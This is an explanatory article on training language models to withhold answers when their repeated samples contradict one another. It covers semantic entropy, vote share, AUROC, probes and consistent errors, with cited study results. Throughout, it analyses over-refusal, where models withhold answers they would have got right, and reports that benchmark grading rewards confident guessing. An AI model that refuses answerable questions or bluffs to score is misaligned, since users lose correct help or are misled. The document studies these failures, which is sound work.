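# Training language models to withhold answers when they contradict themselves, without making them refuse too much

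## Abstention, self-contradiction and over-refusal: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It will normally answer any question, even if it learned little or nothing about the subject in training. A model abstains when it declines to commit to an answer because the answer would be too likely to be wrong. Developers can train models to abstain, but this training can also teach them to withhold answers they would have got right.

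The simplest way to check whether an answer is unreliable is to ask the question again. Suppose a user asks a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, what year the road bridge in a small town opened. Six replies give 1931, three give 1934 and one gives 1928. The bridge opened only once, so at least four replies are wrong. A user who saw only one reply would have no hint of this, because all ten state their year equally plainly.

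### Why the same question gets different answers

*A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that a model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. If the model puts 60% on 1931, 30% on 1934 and 10% on 1928, ten draws should split about six, three and one.

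A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

If we treat the year of the bridge as a single draw, the probabilities stay at 60, 30 and 10% at T = 1. They become 78, 20 and 2% at T = 0.5, and 47, 33 and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so all ten replies give 1931 even though the model's own probabilities are still 60, 30 and 10%. A count of agreeing answers therefore means little unless we also know the temperature.

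Self-contradiction here means that two or more outputs of the same model cannot all be true. "It opened in 1931" and "The opening was in 1931" differ only in wording, so measures such as semantic entropy first group answers by meaning. The vote share is the fraction of answers that agree with the most common one, which is 0.6 in the bridge example. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word confabulation for answers a model gives without the knowledge to support them, and treats incompatible answers across samples as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

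Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The word has one, but over ten trials the model answered "2" or "3", so its most common answer was wrong. Counting disagreements cannot catch a consistent error, which is a wrong answer that a model gives nearly every time. If all ten trials had produced "2", for example, there would have been no disagreements to count.

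### Four outcomes

Suppose the model would give 1931, the most common answer, if it had to answer. If the bridge did open in 1931, withholding the answer is an over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly. If the bridge opened in 1934, the answer would be wrong, so withholding it is a justified abstention.

Nobody can tell an over-refusal from a justified abstention when the decision is made, because the difference depends on whether the withheld answer is correct. Suppose a hundred questions like the one about the bridge each have a vote share of 0.6, and the most common answer is right on sixty of them. Answering them all gives forty wrong answers, while withholding them all avoids those errors but causes sixty over-refusals. Any rule that withholds doubtful answers will cause some over-refusal, but a designer can choose how much to accept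 for each error avoided.

Coverage is the fraction of all questions that receive an answer, and risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later, peer-reviewed version of their argument. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

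| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 79% |

When Kalai and colleagues told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, about six points more than before. If its results on the questions it had already been answering stayed the same, then of the 63% of questions it had abstained on, about six points were over-refusals and the other 57 or so were justified abstentions. SimpleQA is a hard quiz, though, and abstaining as often on easier questions would lose more correct answers.

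Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still give users wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly, and states 0% confidence in each answer, has no calibration error.

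### Ways of not answering

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention broadly as refusing to answer a query, and treats it as a spectrum. A model that fully abstains gives no answer. A model that partially abstains might say that it cannot answer and then suggest what the answer could be. The survey calls such a reply self-contradictory, but this contradiction is within one reply, whereas a model can also contradict itself across several replies to the same question. The survey lists five kinds of wording that count as abstention: the model says it cannot assist, disputes the question, sets out several views without choosing, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or declines for lack of knowledge or certainty. Ignoring or reframing the question counts instead as a failure to follow instructions.

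In their framework, these wordings reflect three separate checks, each scored from 0 to 1: whether anyone could answer the query, how confident the model is in its own response, and whether the query and response agree with human values. If any score is 0, the system abstains completely. Abstention in the narrower sense, declining because an answer is too likely to be wrong, belongs to the confidence check, and the other two checks need different treatment.

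A safety refusal belongs to the values check. The model declines because the request looks harmful, and it may know the answer. Asking it ten times would not show whether the refusal was right. A safety refusal can use the same words as another kind of abstention. "I can't help with that" fits both a request for a stranger's home address and the question about the bridge. A researcher who finds abstentions by matching key words, a method that Wen and colleagues record in the literature, can therefore easily count one as the other.

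For the bridge, that sentence would be a poor reply in any case, because it doesn't engage with the question. Suspending judgement is more useful. The model replies that the year is most likely 1931, possibly 1934, but that it is not certain. The user then knows that the town archive is worth a visit and which two years to check first. Both replies are abstentions because neither commits the model to a year, but only the second tells the user what the ten samples contained.

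*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested models on questions that nobody can answer. It asked 57 models to classify each of 200 made-up species names and told them that they could reply "NA" for an unknown species. About a third of the roughly 11,400 replies assigned a property to an organism that does not exist. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model, gpt-5-nano, to 92% for the worst, llama-3.2-3b-instruct. This kind of test cannot detect over-refusal, because every abstention on an invented species is justified and a model that replied "NA" to everything would get a perfect score. Detecting over-refusal requires questions with known answers, some of which the model can get right.

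The bridge question has an answer, and another model may know it. Whether this model should answer depends on its own knowledge, which does not necessarily become easier to judge as the model improves. Partial knowledge makes the decision hard, whereas a model with no relevant knowledge can simply say that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and is asked a question in that language.

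### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to two stages of training. In pretraining the model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing true statements with a seemingly easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting, since one can label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Their theorem then links the two error rates:

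err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of statements that the model misclassifies as valid or erroneous ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. A birthday that never occurs in the training text follows no pattern, and if the model can only guess at random whether a date is right, err_iiv is one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is small for a well-calibrated model. The lower bound on err is then close to 1. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

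This does not make false answers inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to the rest never errs, though it isn't a calibrated imitation of text. Later training could move a model in that direction, but according to the second half of the argument it only partly does so, because most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so answering scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. For the bridge, 1931 earns 0.6 points on average if the model's probabilities are accurate, and even 1928 earns 0.1. The formal proof assumes only that every question has some answer that would earn the point and that the list of possible answers is finite. At least one answer must then have a positive chance of being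 right, and giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining.

To see how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful reply would probably earn 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6, so bluffing may still score higher than admitting ignorance. The sample is small and dates from mid-2025, but developers quoted these tests when they released models.

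In the table above, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also tried a small version of the bridge procedure on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system answered "I don't know". For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9% (calculated from the published scores), and right answers fell from 71% to 61%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When each error was penalized by 1 point, the check raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28.

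The incentive to guess is real, but whether it explains why a given model guesses is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, that the model cannot retrieve the fact and that training rewards it for not abstaining, but do not separate them experimentally. The paper presents its own work as a complement to their argument, not a correction. GPT-5-mini left 63% of questions unanswered, which also suggests that a developer can resist the pressure of the leaderboards. Better benchmarks might not be enough, since training has other sources of the same bias. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward models trained on their ratings inherit that preference.

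Other objections concern the remedy. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state the penalty for an error, so that a model can abstain when its confidence is below a matching threshold. They concede that real users rarely state such a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but warns of the damage to user experience. Its author, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, adds in Stuff's reprint that judging whether an answer is certain enough takes far more computation than guessing, however cheap chips become. The point about computation is fair, since the ten bridge answers take about ten times as much as one. It is also a good reason to train the behaviour into the model, because developers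 then do most of the repeated sampling once, during training, instead of repeating it for every user.

The developer first asks the model each question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. The developer then has to check, on questions with known answers, that more disagreement goes with more errors, and only then set the level of disagreement at which an answer is withheld. Either the model is trained to apply this threshold itself, or it is left unchanged and a separate program selects which answers to release. Someone must also decide what the user reads in place of a withheld answer. The final evaluation has to count the right answers withheld as well as the wrong ones.

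## Measuring how far a model's answers disagree

The years in ten replies about the bridge are easy to compare because each reply contains one number. But most answers are phrases or sentences, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for such answers that much later work has adopted.

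### Grouping short answers by meaning

The procedure starts with M answers to the same question (ten in the main experiments). A second model then groups the answers by meaning, using entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The bridge opened in May 1931" entails "The bridge opened in 1931", but the reverse does not hold, since the bridge might have opened in June. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. The model's input also includes the question, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own but is a complete answer to "What is the capital of France?"

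A program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group it starts a new one. The bridge replies form three groups, of six, three and one. If |C_i| is the number of answers in group i, that group's share is p_i = |C_i|/M, and the two measures are:

vote share = max_i p_i

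semantic entropy = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

For the bridge, the vote share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 for the bridge.

The vote share depends only on the largest group, whereas entropy depends on all of them. Suppose six of ten replies give 1931 and the other four give 1934. The vote share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67. If the other four each give a different year, the vote share is still 0.6 but the entropy rises to 1.23.

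Farquhar and colleagues' main version uses probabilities instead of counts. For each group, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled wordings, then rescales the group totals to add up to 1. Long sentences have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the method averages the log-probability per token before adding. Farquhar and colleagues found that the version with counts, which needs only the text of the answers, performed about as well. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that these probabilities can shift a lot when the model changes slightly. Counting does not remove that problem, since the model draws its samples from the same probabilities.

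Skipping the grouping step can badly distort the result. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" five times and "The capital is Paris" five times. Comparing raw strings gives two answers, with a vote share of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. Grouping by meaning gives one answer, with a vote share of 1 and an entropy of 0. If all ten replies were worded differently, the string entropy would be 2.30, and the capital of France would look far more doubtful than the year of the bridge. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, point out that this sensitivity to wording limits string entropy to answers of a few words.

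Answers in a fixed format don't need a model to sort them. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, extract the final number or the chosen letter from each reply and treat 26 and 26.00 as the same answer. They report that this works about as well as semantic entropy on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and formatting tasks. However, their version of semantic entropy also grouped these answers by exact match, which largely explains the similar results.

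### Contradictions between different questions

A model can also contradict itself when the question is reworded. In a paraphrase test, the researcher asks "What year did the bridge open?" and "The bridge opened in which year?", pools the answers and applies the same grouping and formulas. If one wording always produces 1931 and the other always 1934, repeating either question alone would show no disagreement. The paraphrases must have the same correct answer. "When did builders finish the bridge?" might have a different one, since a bridge can be finished months before it opens.

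The form of a request can change a model's answer even without random sampling. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares questions about single facts with longer questions that ask for several facts at once. The models always chose the most likely next token. Most models were right on 30–50% of the facts in either form, and almost all were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time. Some facts must therefore have come out right in one form and wrong in the other.

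Logically linked questions allow a stricter test. The correct answer is yes to exactly one of "Did the bridge open in 1931?" and "Is it false that the bridge opened in 1931?" If the model answers yes to the first in a fraction a of samples and to the second in a fraction b, then a + b should equal 1. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the sum is too high by 0.3. Some of that excess may come from a general tendency to answer yes, which researchers can estimate using pairs of questions about facts the model has learned well. Other logical links can be tested too. For example, a model that answers that the bridge opened in 1931 should not answer no when asked whether it opened before 1940.

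A model's later verdict on its own output can also conflict with that output. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then, in a new prompt, to judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct. It then has to solve its own question, and sometimes it picks a different option. Since some agreement arises by chance, they adjust the raw agreement rate C for the chance rate c:

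adjusted agreement = (C − c) / (1 − c)

For a yes/no verdict, c is 0.5, so a raw agreement of 80% becomes a score of 0.6. The ten models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example they had given of a concept, but only 0.60 when they judged lists of examples. A low score does not show whether the output or the verdict is wrong. The more consistent models also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had identified, so a high score does not guarantee correct answers.

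The challenge test happens within one conversation. After the model answers 1931, the researcher replies either "Are you sure?" or "I think it was 1934" and records whether the answer changes. The second reply adds information that a model with little knowledge of the bridge may reasonably consider. "Are you sure?" adds none, so a change after it is better evidence that the first answer was a guess. Even then, training may have taught the model to defer to users, so it might abandon an answer it would otherwise repeat ten times out of ten. The researcher should also count changes to right and wrong first answers separately, because changing a wrong answer may correct it.

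### Contradictions in long texts

A short biography may state a dozen facts, and two versions sampled from a model rarely include all the same ones. Grouping whole passages by meaning would put nearly every sample in its own group, so researchers check long texts one sentence or one claim at a time.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. For every sentence in the original, a model read each of the 20 versions and answered whether it supported the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence that five versions support and fifteen do not would score 0.75. They also tried comparing the passages with an entailment model, a measure of sentence similarity, automatically written quiz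 questions, and counts of how often each word appears across the versions.

Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Averaged over a passage, the yes/no scores correlated at 0.78 with the annotators' scores. The entailment model reached 0.74, and the word counts, which needed the least computation, reached 0.65. GPT-3's own token probabilities reached at most 0.58. These results come from a single model that made errors in most of its sentences. The yes/no question also has a weakness, because a version that leaves out a person's birthplace counts against the sentence as much as one that names a different town.

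Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, dealt with omissions by making the model write about the same fact twice. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955. A small program reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and deleted the object. Given the preceding text and the subject and relation, ChatGPT filled the gap with 1960. A checking model was given both sentences, explained whether they conflicted, and then answered yes or no. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both years were wrong. Annotators found that both sentences were wrong in 63% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs.

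They applied this to 360 descriptions of 30 subjects. GPT-4 contradicted itself on 15.7% of sentences, ChatGPT on 17.7%, Llama 2 70B on 19.0% and Vicuna-13B on 22.9%. When ChatGPT checked its own texts, 84% of the sentence pairs it flagged were real contradictions, and it caught 83% of the real ones. A reader of the descriptions would not notice these contradictions, because only one sentence of each pair appears in the text.

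To score the claims in biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used a model to split each biography into separate claims and, for each claim, write six questions that it could answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. A claim's score is the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, averaged over the six questions. GPT-4 often declined to answer, and identical replies of "unknown" would have an entropy of 0, just like identical confident answers. They therefore set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

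More recent work counts contradictions that a reader would see. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used o4-mini to find conflicting passages.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.66 |

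GPT-5 made 0.09 errors per story, or about one error in every eleven stories. These rates are far below 15.7% of sentences, probably largely because the tests differ. A model writing a story has its earlier sentences as input and can stay consistent with them, even with details it invented. In Mündler and colleagues' test, the model wrote its second sentence without access to the first. Few contradictions within one text are therefore weak evidence that the model has accurate information about its subject. The stories are also fiction, and the errors include clashes with the setting, such as an iPhone in Victorian London.

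The checker may also have missed some contradictions. In one experiment in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o correctly judged whether a document contradicted itself about 74% of the time. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI peer reviewers on scientific papers with planted contradictions and finds that the reviewers perform rather poorly. Yet human raters thought that 34% of 50 sampled contradictions fitted badly with the neighbouring sentences, which should have made those easier to spot.

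### Samples, temperature and cost

More samples make the measurement steadier, but the model has to generate each one. The table below shows how the number of samples affects the measurement in the bridge example, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% as before. The third column is the standard error, the typical distance between the share of samples that give 1931 and that answer's true probability of 0.6.

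| Samples | Chance that all agree | Standard error | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.15 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.11 | 3.00 |

Two samples would miss the disagreement almost half the time. Five would usually reveal it, though they measure its size only roughly. Arana and colleagues, who used five, argue that the most informative distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement. For long passages, a few samples may be enough. When Manakul and colleagues cut the number of samples from 20 to 4, the correlation with human scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, perhaps because a passage's score averages over many sentences. Having few samples also tends to understate the entropy, since rare answers often don't appear. A threshold chosen for ten samples therefore doesn't carry over to five.

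Raising the temperature raises the entropy. For the bridge, the expected split has an entropy of 0.59 at T = 0.5, 0.90 at T = 1 and 1.04 at T = 2. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at T = 1 to see the spread of answers, and drew one more answer at T = 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt. They also used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, here 90%. For the bridge, 1931 and 1934 together reach 90%, so the model would never answer 1928. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method is not particularly sensitive to such settings, but the entropy values still change, so a developer should fix the settings before choosing a threshold.

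The sorting model can be small or large. Farquhar and colleagues compared DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge entailment, with general-purpose language models. They chose GPT-3.5 for single sentences because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters, but DeBERTa did better on the short answers in the biography test. Tjandra and colleagues used semantic entropy to pick training examples for abstention. Sorting with Llama 3 70B gave them better models than sorting with DeBERTa for sentence-length answers, but the two were about equal for answers of a few words.

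An option that takes less computation is to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and group answers whose embeddings are similar. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) does this with a multilingual model and a cut-off of 0.75 cosine similarity, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. This looks risky for dates and quantities, because "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1934" differ in a single digit, and a measure of general similarity could easily group them together.

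Sorting ten answers by meaning takes 9 comparisons if they all mean the same thing and up to 45 if they don't, and each comparison may need an entailment check in both directions. Long texts take much more computation. The biography method needs 18 new answers for each claim, or about 130 for an average biography in Farquhar and colleagues' test. Mündler and colleagues sample only one alternative for each fact, but their prompts repeat all the preceding text. ChatGPT used an average of 259 tokens to write a description, and finding the contradictions in it took 79 times as many. At 2023 prices, that came to about four cents per description, which is affordable for an important document but expensive to spend on every reply from a popular chatbot.

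### Predicting semantic entropy from internal states

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a way to avoid repeated sampling once the system is in use. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists. To train it, the developer runs the full procedure on a set of questions, labels each question as having high or low semantic entropy, and fits the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. In its simplest form the probe is a weighted sum turned into a probability:

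P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The trained probe needs the hidden states from only one answer (*ShED-HD*, 2025). *SEReDeEP* (2025) applies such probes to systems that look up documents before answering, and cites the computation that semantic entropy requires as the reason for using them.

The training questions don't need answer keys, because the labels come from disagreement among the model's own answers. But the probe also learns any mistakes made in grouping those answers. Outside researchers can build a probe only if they can read the model's hidden states, which many commercial services do not expose. The probe could also be less accurate on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier to predict whether answers were correct, and it became less accurate when tested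 on questions from a different source than its training questions. A probe trained on semantic entropy might lose less accuracy, but a developer should test it on new kinds of questions before relying on it.

### Different answers that do not conflict

Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of a model's answers differ, so it can be high even when every answer is correct. If someone asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, then 11, 13, 17 and 19 are all right. A model that picks evenly among them has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, well above the 0.90 for the bridge. A system that withholds answers with high entropy would refuse this question, even though the model gets it right every time. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not distinguish between uncertainty from limited information and uncertainty in the data itself. Asking for the smallest prime above 10 would leave only one correct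 answer, but users often ask open questions on purpose.

Answers can also differ only in how precise they are. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a probable confabulation. Lists cause the same problem. In an example from Tjandra and colleagues, one reply says that Simple Simon met a pie-man and another that he met a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. The replies are compatible but still end up in different groups.

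One remedy is a looser rule. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule groups 1998 with 1 October 1998, but it can also group answers that disagree. For example, "the 1930s" is compatible with both 1931 and 1934. If "the 1930s" comes first, the program compares every later answer with it and puts both years in its group.

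Another option is to count contradictions directly. Entailment models can label a pair of answers as a contradiction, or as neutral when neither answer implies or rules out the other. The ten bridge replies form 45 pairs, of which 27 contradict each other, a rate of 0.6. The dates for BSkyB would score 0, as would the prime numbers if the entailment model accounts for the question having several correct answers. This method requires checking all 45 pairs for each question, even when all ten answers agree.

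## Checking whether disagreement predicts error

Before training a model to withhold answers when its samples disagree, a developer should check that those answers are wrong more often than the rest. This requires questions with known answers, so that a program can mark the model's most common answer to each question as right or wrong. If right and wrong answers have similar vote shares (the fraction of samples that gave the most common answer), no threshold on vote share will separate them, and disagreement is not useful for this model on these questions.

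### AUROC

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 if the score is no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

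Suppose a model gets three questions right, with vote shares of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong, with vote shares of 0.6 and 0.4. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in five pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or 0.92. If the model also gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten on a sixth question, that error would tie with one right answer and score above the other two, and the AUROC would fall to 6/9, or 0.67.

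The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare measures with different scales, such as vote share and token probability. It does not measure calibration or the number of errors that would remain at a particular threshold.

On multiple-choice tests even a perfect confidence score would fall short of 1, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out the maximum for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If a is the model's accuracy and c the chance of a lucky guess, the model knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and:

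maximum AUROC = K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

The first term is the share of right answers that the model got without guessing, which can all score above the errors. The second covers the lucky guesses, which can't be told apart from unlucky ones and so score above them only half the time. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. By this formula, it answered about 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The maximum AUROC is therefore 0.735, and the actual value of 0.605 looks less poor by comparison.

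### Evidence that disagreement predicts error

Farquhar and colleagues produced the founding result by testing six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. The AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. These figures count every kind of error, including consistent errors that sampling cannot reveal, so a large share of the errors must have varied from sample to sample.

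Arana and colleagues ran a smaller test on newer models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). Each model answered 130 prompts five times. The counts of right answers below are calculated from the published error counts.

| Five answers | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 381 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Any disagreement | 38 | 61 | 61.6% |

These counts give an AUROC for the simplest possible score, whether or not all five answers agree. Of the right answers, 91% were unanimous, and of the wrong ones, 60% were not. Because this score has only two values, its AUROC is the average of these two shares, or 0.76. AUROC varied a lot with the task. For the entropy of the five answers, it was 0.96 on instructions such as "use no digits", but only 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

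Agreement is a weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition, with 50 samples per question. Accuracy rose with vote share in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). On GPQA, the full-size GPT-4.1 had a vote share of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed with each other less often but were about as accurate.

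The participants did not record the exact model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions using known versions. GPT-4.1 again had a higher average vote share than mini, 0.89 to 0.82, and both got 48% right.

Some of this agreement reflected the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it kept choosing the same content on only 35% of the questions. The sample is small, but it is easy to guard against this problem by shuffling the options between samples and counting how often the model picks the same content, whatever its letter.

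The error rate among agreeing answers was 9.5% in one study and 48% in the other. The studies used different cut-offs, but the difficulty of the questions probably explains most of the gap. A developer who runs the check on school mathematics will learn little about how far to trust agreement on graduate chemistry, so the test questions should resemble those that users ask.

Disagreement also predicts error in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Althoubi sampled Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B eight times per question. With reasoning switched on, agreement among the answers predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.94 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and of 0.81 and 0.83 on four other benchmarks. With reasoning switched off, all four figures were slightly higher.

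### Comparing agreement with other signals

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so a developer needs to know whether a signal from a single answer could predict error equally well. The simplest candidate is token probability, usually the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Another is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. The developer shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true". A probe can also predict correctness from the model's hidden states. Unlike a probe for semantic entropy, it has to be trained on graded answers.

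In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698 and a probe-like classifier 0.687, both well below semantic entropy's. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap could be smaller for larger models. Ding compared signals on 50 GPQA questions and found a correlation with correctness of 0.31 for vote share, 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Fifty questions are too few to rank these signals.

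Token probability can be misleading in reasoning models. Althoubi fitted a combined score to six signals and examined their weights. For Qwen3-8B, the score treated a high probability on the final answer as a sign of correctness with reasoning off, but as a sign of error with reasoning on. A likely explanation is that the written reasoning has already settled the answer, so the probability reflects how firmly the reasoning did so, not whether the answer is right. The combined score was no better than agreement alone on benchmarks it had not been fitted to.

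Even output length had an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of competition problems, probably because harder problems need longer working. It was much weaker on multiple-choice tests, and it transferred to new benchmarks worse than any other signal. But it takes no extra computation, so a more elaborate signal should at least beat it.

### Consistent errors

Ten identical answers can all be wrong, because repeated sampling shows only which answers the model is likely to give. If the model assigns 98% probability to a wrong year for the bridge, all ten samples will give that year about 82% of the time.

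Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors directly. They took the model's most likely answer and drew 15 more at T = 0.5. They counted an error as consistent if the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing. Some of these errors would have shown disagreement at a higher temperature. For example, if a wrong answer has 90% probability at T = 1 and there is only one alternative, all 15 samples would give the wrong answer 21% of the time at T = 1, but 83% of the time at T = 0.5.

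They then measured how well each signal separated right answers from each kind of error. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

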